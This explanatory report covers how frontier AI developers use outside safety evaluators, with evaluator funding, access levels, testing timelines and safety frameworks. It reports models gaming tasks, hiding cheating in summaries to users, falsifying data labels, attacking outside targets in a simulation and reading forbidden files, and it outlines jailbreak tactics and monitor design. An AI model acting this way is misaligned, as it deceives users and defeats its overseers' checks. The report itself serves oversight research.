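# How AI developers depend on outside safety evaluators, and what happens when testing is unavailable

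## What is external safety testing, and who does it?

External safety testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for the company that trained it. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They test their own models and also give access to outside evaluators: nonprofits, a few businesses, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the work is pre-release testing, done before the public or customers can use a model. External testing mostly relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer can usually decide who gets access to which model and for how long.

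### What an evaluation measures

Many evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, which are skills that would help a person do grave harm or help a model act beyond human control. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio worked with the Center for AI Safety to build the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam in laboratory troubleshooting. The test has 322 questions, according to *Latest from the FMF*, a notice from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 post about the test, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By August 2026, frontier models outscored every expert SecureBio had tested, according to the organisation's *Building a three day early warning*.

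A high exam score does not show that a model would help someone build a weapon. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the organisation's year, treats the link between scores and real-world danger as an open question. Uplift studies get closer to an answer. Researchers compare how well people do a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task when using an AI model and when using existing tools such as internet search. But these studies are slow and hard to design, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and researchers cannot run one for every risk.

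Evaluators also test the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that keep a model from giving dangerous help. If a model refuses to explain one step of a crime, for example, a tester might reword the request, present it as fiction or split it into innocent-looking parts, and record which attempts succeed. The developer can then fix the weaknesses. A capability score can't replace a safeguard test, because a model's capabilities don't determine how strong its safeguards are.

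Testers also study a model's tendencies to misbehave when nobody has asked it to, which researchers call propensities. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4.5 programming tasks that had no honest solution and told it to report any task that was infeasible. The model still cheated in 35% of cases. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR, has highlighted this result from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers the models' handling of forbidden requests, their cheating on tasks and their safety when operating a computer. It also includes a detailed assessment of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended.

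### What evaluators get to work with

Evaluators who test a model before release often work with a checkpoint, a version saved during training, because the finished model may not exist yet. The released model may differ from the checkpoint. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it disclosed in the model card, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that UK AISI had tested a "near-final model". Testing even the final checkpoint can be too late to expose a problem that arose earlier in development, so Apollo Research now argues for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee.

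Refusals also make testing difficult, because a model's refusal to discuss a pathogen doesn't show whether it could help someone grow one. Some developers therefore supply a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, so that evaluators can measure the most the model can do. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Without such a version, evaluators must spend part of their time breaking the safeguards before they can measure what the model can do.

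Evaluators also have different levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine or alter the model's internal workings.

All of this matters for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. In 2023, ARC Evals, the project that became METR, described how it did this while testing whether a model could keep itself running on a rented server, earn money and copy itself. Software repeatedly prompted the model for its next action, ran the action if it was safe and legal, and returned the result. If the model tried to send an email, a researcher received it and replied as the recipient. The researchers watched where the model got stuck, adjusted the instructions slightly and tried again.

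UK AISI uses the same kind of supporting software (scaffolding), varies the model's settings, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on the skill being tested. It acknowledges that a motivated attacker might still get much more out of a model than it does. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability. If an evaluator tunes a model on the same tasks that later count towards its score, the score will be too high, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has the ability to do it, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough, and users will have months to make further attempts.

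### The main evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It began by measuring what agents can do and now also studies whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone could detect it. Donations provide most of its funding, including money from UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' staff, though the companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models. This policy makes hiring harder because, as Barnes has explained, METR has to assess increasingly intricate safety arguments and competes with the developers for people who can do that. Donors have so far met its funding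 needs, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides this. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release and, by its own account, ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Philanthropy paid for its early work, including a $2,178,700 grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Apollo Research (2026) announced a first investment round led by the venture firm 50Y. Donors still support part of the research. A separate arm builds products, including Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents described in Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). The company is seeking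 its first customers among the businesses furthest ahead in building or using agents, so a developer could be Apollo's customer while Apollo tests its models.

SecureBio covers biology. Besides the virology exam, it has built tests of whether agents can complete parts of a dangerous workflow, such as using specialised biological models to redesign a viral protein. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents could operate the protein-design tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a design task with many steps. SecureBio's income is more mixed than METR's. It has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence fees from several frontier developers that use its tests, a CAISI contract and a share in a European contract. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added $17.2 million. That grant can be spent only on SecureBio's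 separate work on detecting outbreaks, and SecureBio says it doesn't restrict what any part of the organisation can publish.

Other evaluators receive industry money by the same route. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and SecureBio among the recipients, along with FAR.AI and Faculty AI, which also probe models for weaknesses.

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It has the widest range of the five, covering cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, safeguards, autonomous behaviour, and influence over people's opinions. It receives £66 million a year in public money, according to UK AISI's *About*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's 2025 spending plans set aside £240 million for it. In October 2026 ministers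 promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It focuses on national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical risks. It received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year, told a hearing that it needed closer to $100 million. In half a year, METR, a charity, raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

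### From pilots to government agreements

The practice dates from early 2023, when Barnes led ARC Evals inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In an interview that year, she argued that someone should check that powerful systems are safe before anyone builds them, and certainly before they get access to the internet (Barnes, in *Crash Testing GPT-4*). Her team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In March 2023 she reported that neither could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own, although the models completed several of the necessary steps, such as getting people to do things for them. The project left ARC and took the name METR in December 2023.

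Some people took these tests, the most famous early example of outside testing, for audits, but METR later described them as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or else research collaborations. ARC worked under a non-disclosure agreement, was neither entitled nor required to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform the decision to release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgment.

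Governments entered the field later in 2023, and Anthropic welcomed them. In an early policy statement, *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the company disclosed that it had hired a third party to look for misuses relevant to national security, and argued for more funding so that NIST could take a central role. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute that year, and the two signed a memorandum of understanding. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared its results with the American one. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

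Both institutes then changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and DSIT (2025), its parent department, presented the change as a reset. The American one became CAISI that June and kept much the same work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On May 5, 2026, weeks after a director was removed four days into the job, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so five major developers were now voluntarily giving the US government early access to their models. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

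### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People often use "audit" for anything an outsider does at an AI company. The word can refer to three activities that require different evidence and justify different conclusions.

Testing a model means running it and measuring what it does. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, both before release. A test result applies to one checkpoint under one set of conditions.

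A reviewer of a risk argument starts with the developer's risk report, which makes a case for how much danger its models pose and why, and checks whether the evidence in it supports the conclusion. According to Barnes, such arguments depend more and more on the details of how a developer trained its models and built its protections, which prompting the models would not reveal. Reviews can also follow a different schedule from model releases. METR published its assessments of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5. A reader who mistakes either assessment for a pre-release test will assume METR made measurements that it may not have made.

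To audit compliance, an auditor needs a rule to check against and enough access to establish whether the company followed it. In 2023, ARC Evals considered certifying companies that met voluntary safety standards, but had not decided whether to set any such standards. UK AISI regards the science as too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. Neither institute enforces rules. The European Union's AI Office does have binding powers over frontier AI, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes it as the first such regulator anywhere, with authority from August 2, 2026.

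## What do developers rely on outside evaluators for?

Little outside testing is compulsory, so developers usually arrange it because they expect to benefit. A developer may lack expertise in a particular area, need more people to attack a model before launch, or want an outsider to check conclusions it would like to be true. It may also hope that the public and regulators will trust an outsider's findings more than its own.

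All four motives applied to two releases in the summer of 2026. On June 9 Anthropic launched a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted organisations, has fewer. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6, which it made broadly available in July. The most capable version of GPT-5.6 is called Sol.

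### Expertise the company lacks

An AI company can't employ specialists in every field where its models might do harm. Biological defence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), they found it more capable than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, with more realistic plans and better self-criticism. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological design, one of which compared the model with 57 leading people in the field.

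In another exercise, six biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus, working with a specialist in using language models. Three of the six teams included an expert in plant disease. Independent graders rated two of the teams without such an expert above all three teams that had one. Anthropic treated this as the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new biological weapons. It concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for that danger, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It then restricted Fable 5's help with frontier biology research by adding new classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

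In cybersecurity, UK AISI has built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 and the older GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Because UK AISI can test unreleased models from rival companies on the same range, it can make comparisons that no single developer could. The ranges are easier than real networks, though, because they are small and nobody is defending them.

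Governments keep much of what they know about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons secret. A company without access to that knowledge can't write a test that draws on it or recognise when a model's answer comes dangerously close to revealing it. The classified testing that CAISI's agreements allow could fill this gap, but a government is unlikely to publish the results, so this is the hardest form of reliance for the public to assess.

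### More people to attack the safeguards

A developer has limited staff to work on a model in the weeks before launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the final month by moving staff from other teams. It also brought in outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

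Gray Swan, a security company, ran a competition that paid people for successful attacks. By June 5, the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. This is limited evidence that the safeguards hold, because the public competition used an older model with similar safeguards, and participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a determined attacker would. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting one technique to the launch version of the safeguards and used it to make the older model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

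OpenAI gave four private organisations access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, and they tested it for more than a month. They could watch the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Most had worked with OpenAI over many launches, so they did not have to learn its systems from scratch. OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch.

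### A check on the company's own judgement

A company that wants to launch a model has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. METR, for example, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete by itself, measured by the time a person would need. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. METR therefore declined to treat the estimate as a robust measurement. OpenAI interpreted the cheating more favourably, suggesting that it might reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent.

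METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. But it relied partly on incident reports that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check depended on the company's candour.

UK AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, but it played this down or left it out when summarising the work for the user. The institute concluded that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning is more reliable than one that sees only its actions and messages. OpenAI's own experiments had also found some kinds of misbehaviour to be more common in Sol than in GPT-5.5, so the outside testing mostly confirmed and added detail about a problem the company knew about.

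### Credibility

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cited thousands of hours of adversarial testing by the US government, UK AISI and private organisations, and said none of them had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

According to the system card, however, UK AISI was still testing on release day. Within a few hours of getting access, its staff had developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably make it finish a long one. The institute described these as interim results from a compressed testing period and warned against using the speed of its progress to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models. Anthropic's public claim was consistent with this account, but a reader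 who saw only the claim would have thought that UK AISI had finished testing and that the test had gone well.

### How a finding reaches the release decision

Outside evaluators give Anthropic and OpenAI evidence, but the companies make the decisions themselves. Anthropic's specialists write up what the tests show about a model's dangerous capabilities and collect comments from colleagues. The material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the model changes Anthropic's assessment of risk. Outside evaluators' results contribute to that assessment and to the decision to launch. At OpenAI, an internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation before the company decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

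The developer also decides how much a finding matters. An outside tester saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it.

OpenAI's own work on GPT-5.6 followed a vulnerability from discovery to retest. The company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks about reproducing known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model, Sol, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards running, the attack initially succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI added protections and reran the attack, the rate fell to zero.

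UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then changed the system. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering a flaw and building an exploit for it, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected that more testing would turn up similar ones.

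UK AISI succeeded partly because it could read the exact wording of the safety policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, none of which a real attacker would see. OpenAI also accepts that every model probably has some universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them difficult to find and relies on further defences, such as reviewing and banning suspicious accounts. Even so, OpenAI's retest showed only that one known attack no longer worked, while UK AISI kept finding new ones.

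### Outside results that stopped or changed a release

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Anthropic's Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls came on June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

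Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

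This is a clear case of an outside finding that stopped a release and changed a model's safeguards, and it included a retest. But Anthropic had not hired Amazon to test the model, and the decision to act on Amazon's finding was political. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on what happened. It describes a struggle among presidential advisers in which CAISI was only peripherally involved.

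GPT-5.6 was also delayed. On June 26 OpenAI released it only to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked for a staggered launch, reportedly over similar worries about cyber attacks. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of government access process becoming the norm. The four private red teams were still testing the model during the delay, so OpenAI probably had more time to act on their findings.

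The response to a finding depended on who decided what to do about it, not on how serious it was. UK AISI's jailbreaks let GPT-5.6 carry out long offensive tasks, but OpenAI itself decided how to respond, and it launched the model after addressing the jailbreaks the institute had reported. Amazon's technique was narrower, at least by Anthropic's account, but the US government chose to act on Amazon's report, and Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks. In these two launches, contracted evaluators could get safeguards changed, but only the government made a company hold a model back.

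### What the safety frameworks promise

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The promises in these frameworks about outside testing give developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it is available and feasible. A developer that can't find a suitable evaluator in time could therefore launch without one and still keep its promise.

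In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve companies' frameworks they examined used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. The researchers objected that outsiders can't use such promises to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

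They scored each framework on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and combined the weighted scores into a total out of 100%. On the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk, for example, Anthropic received 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, three companies received 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail, and the median was zero. Overall, Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that a competitor has already made.

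Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure written commitments. A company may do more than it promises, and it has a legal reason to promise little, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

Anthropic has since replaced the document that earned the top score. Anthropic (2026) says it completely rewrote its framework in February 2026, and that from April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could request outside reviews of risk reports and had to approve the reviewers. In the July version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic aims to have "credible, independent external parties" review the reports. For models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the company plans a review by at least one disinterested outside expert. These commitments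 are more specific than "as appropriate", and the Trust's role gives management less control over outside reviews. But the commitments cover reviews of risk reports, not pre-release tests.

OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

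### The 2024 criticism and practice since

In 2024, critics argued that frontier developers barely used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access to models since its 2023 pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, though many people in AI safety believed it routinely tested models before release. The critics also objected to companies counting brief red-teaming as evaluation. A biologist who spends ten hours trying to get dangerous answers out of a model is doing something quite different from a team that has spent thousands of hours building its tests.

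The criticism was somewhat overstated even then. Google had given paid outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn down its safety filters. Some people in the industry also argued that outside evaluators were slow and that developers were better at finding out what their own models could do.

By 2026 the complaint about quantity no longer applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on outside evaluations by CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. A single evaluator, UK AISI, examined GPT-5.6's cyber abilities, its willingness to sabotage safety research, how easily people could monitor it, and its safeguards. OpenAI also announced plans for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the capabilities of its later Astra model.

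Developers still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in-house. UK AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, which made its testing valuable to Anthropic. But Anthropic withheld its next model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI's pre-release testing and launched it anyway, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

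## How does a pre-release test run, and how much time and access do evaluators get?

A pre-release test has to fit between when a developer has a model worth testing and the planned launch. In that time, the evaluator gets access to the model, adapts its tests, runs them many times, interprets the results and reports its findings to the developer. Most tests since 2024 whose length was published took between three days and three weeks.

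### From the contract to the first run

Access begins with a contract. Developers typically draw up a separate one for each arrangement and rarely publish the terms, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Negotiation takes up staff time on both sides, which is one reason *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends common standards that the parties can adopt without negotiating each point again.

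The developer then chooses a checkpoint to share. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research tested what OpenAI called a near-final, representative version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An evaluator can't confirm that a checkpoint is representative unless it also gets the final model. Asking for more time can make the checkpoint less representative, because a test that starts four weeks before launch has to use an older version, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may change a great deal before release. An evaluator with automated tests could partly avoid this problem by starting early and repeating a sample of the tests on the final version, if the developer supplies it soon enough.

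The model normally stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator gets credentials to send it requests. A low limit on requests can leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics. Useful features may also arrive late or not at all. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days with Astra, including two with high-volume access and visible reasoning. Apollo had never been able to read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra's reasoning showed suspicion of being tested.

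During set-up, the evaluator connects the model to tasks and tools. The test environment should look real to the model but keep it away from real systems. UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a difficult hacking exercise when it appeared to have an internet connection. Other AI models generated the response to everything Astra did, so it couldn't reach any real system. Astra did attack outside targets in the simulation, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. But it often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. UK AISI therefore couldn't tell how far the result applied to real systems.

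Small set-up mistakes can spoil a test. In one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim checkpoints inferred that only one did, because a variable in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI found this by analysing transcripts and has retired the test, partly for that reason.

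Elicitation comes next, and refusals are a constant difficulty. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. So whether Astra passed the baseline depended on how it would have answered the questions it refused. Evaluators can measure much of this, instead of guessing, by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

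Evaluators also treat refusals differently from developers. On its virology exam, SecureBio left out the questions Astra refused and reported a score of 57.8%, while OpenAI counted refusals as correct and reported 63.11%. A reader who didn't know this might think one side had gotten better performance out of the model.

### Why the runs take so long

Running the tasks can take days. Suppose an evaluator has 40 tasks and wants five runs of each, because a model may complete a task once and fail it the next time. If each run takes 8 hours, the test needs 40 × 5 × 8 = 1,600 run-hours. With 20 runs going at once, it takes 80 hours, or more than three days.

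If a tool turns out to have been broken in ten of the tasks, repeating them takes another 400 run-hours, or 20 hours at the same pace. Running the full set again on a helpful-only version of the model adds 80 hours. That brings the total to 180 hours, or seven and a half days, before anyone reads a transcript. The two full sets produced 400 transcripts, and at half an hour each, reading them takes 200 hours, a working week for five people.

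With enough computing capacity for 100 runs at once, the first 80 hours would fall to 16. People would still need about as much time to find the broken tool or decide whether a strange result is real.

Evaluators need many runs to detect rare behaviour. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An evaluator limited to 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a much smaller test would have been enough to detect it.

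### From the results to the system card

A score shows that a model failed a task, but not whether it lacked the skill, refused, hit a fault in the software or held back on purpose. Evaluators have to read at least some transcripts to find out, and this can raise questions that need new experiments. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on Astra's suspicions about the simulation when OpenAI published the system card.

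The evaluator then reports to the developer, often with preliminary findings. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and delivered preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI had six days to respond before it released the model on August 7. When its private red-teamers find a weakness in the safeguards, OpenAI asks them to submit every step of the attack so its staff can reproduce it and fix the weakness.

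Developers can also share information about their own results with evaluators. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a yes-or-no statement could alert an evaluator to a serious mistake in its own test, but Charnock and colleagues class it as a minimal form of disclosure. METR would have needed the internal results to check the claim.

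If the developer changes something in response, someone should test the changed version. This step is easy to skip when a launch is close. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong if outside red-teamers did check the fix, though the public still had to rely on OpenAI for their results.

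Finally, the developer summarises the work in its system card, and the summary can leave out much of the detail. In the opening summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic covered METR's testing of automated AI research in one sentence, reporting that the findings were consistent with its own assessment. It used a very similar sentence for Mythos 5 in June. Readers need METR's own account to tell whether "consistent" means that METR independently reached the same conclusion or only that it found nothing to contradict Anthropic's.

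Cards can also contain mistakes that are discovered after launch. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the original test.

### How much time evaluators have had

Two documents from 2025 give a benchmark of at least 20 business days (four weeks) for testing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes this as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers and most testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies the figure more narrowly, describing it as "often necessary" for the various stages of evaluating a substantially new system.

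The table compares this with practice. Most entries up to GPT-5.5 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to consult the originals, so the last column gives each figure's source.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented time | Original source |
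|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | System card |
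| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
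| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, 2 of them with visible reasoning | System card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | eWeek |

Some figures cover the days on which an evaluator had access, and others cover the period in which it did the work. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini probably describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks. The eight days for Opus 4.5 included a weekend, so UK AISI had about six working days, less than a third of the benchmark. It had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark.

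Of METR's tests, the one of GPT-5 came closest to the benchmark. METR got access exactly 20 working days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether the access lasted until launch day. The red-teamers who worked on GPT-5.6 exceeded the benchmark, but they were testing safeguards, and part of their month fell after OpenAI had begun a limited release.

Testing windows have not grown steadily longer as models have become more capable. METR's window grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, but UK AISI and Apollo had only days with some of the most capable models of 2026. These figures cover only what companies and evaluators chose to disclose. Many outside tests have no published length, and those windows could be longer or shorter.

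A short testing window limits some tests more than others. An evaluator repeating an established test on a slightly improved model may finish in a few days, but developing a new experiment takes longer. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, partly because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious vulnerabilities but lack the time to design new methods, build software suited to the model or repeat failed tests.

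A short test that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence of safety. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the testing window was short and the model often suspected it was being tested.

### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, based on how much time evaluators get, how deeply they can examine the model, and how much information the developer shares with them.

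At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access and basic information. The researchers use "black-box" broadly. Besides sending requests and reading answers, the evaluator can use several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's raw reasoning, and switch off the filters that screen requests and responses. The developer supplies the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), a list of the safeguards with some facts about how well they work, and general statements about its own test results. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days.

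Evaluators can compare the helpful-only version with the released one to separate what the model can do from what it is willing to do. The raw reasoning may show that a model failed because it misunderstood the task, or that it recognised a test and changed its behaviour, which a summary could leave out. With this access, an evaluator can say that it found a dangerous ability, or that a serious search by ordinary means found none. It can't say much about behaviour that its prompts failed to trigger, because no set of prompts covers more than a tiny part of what users might type.

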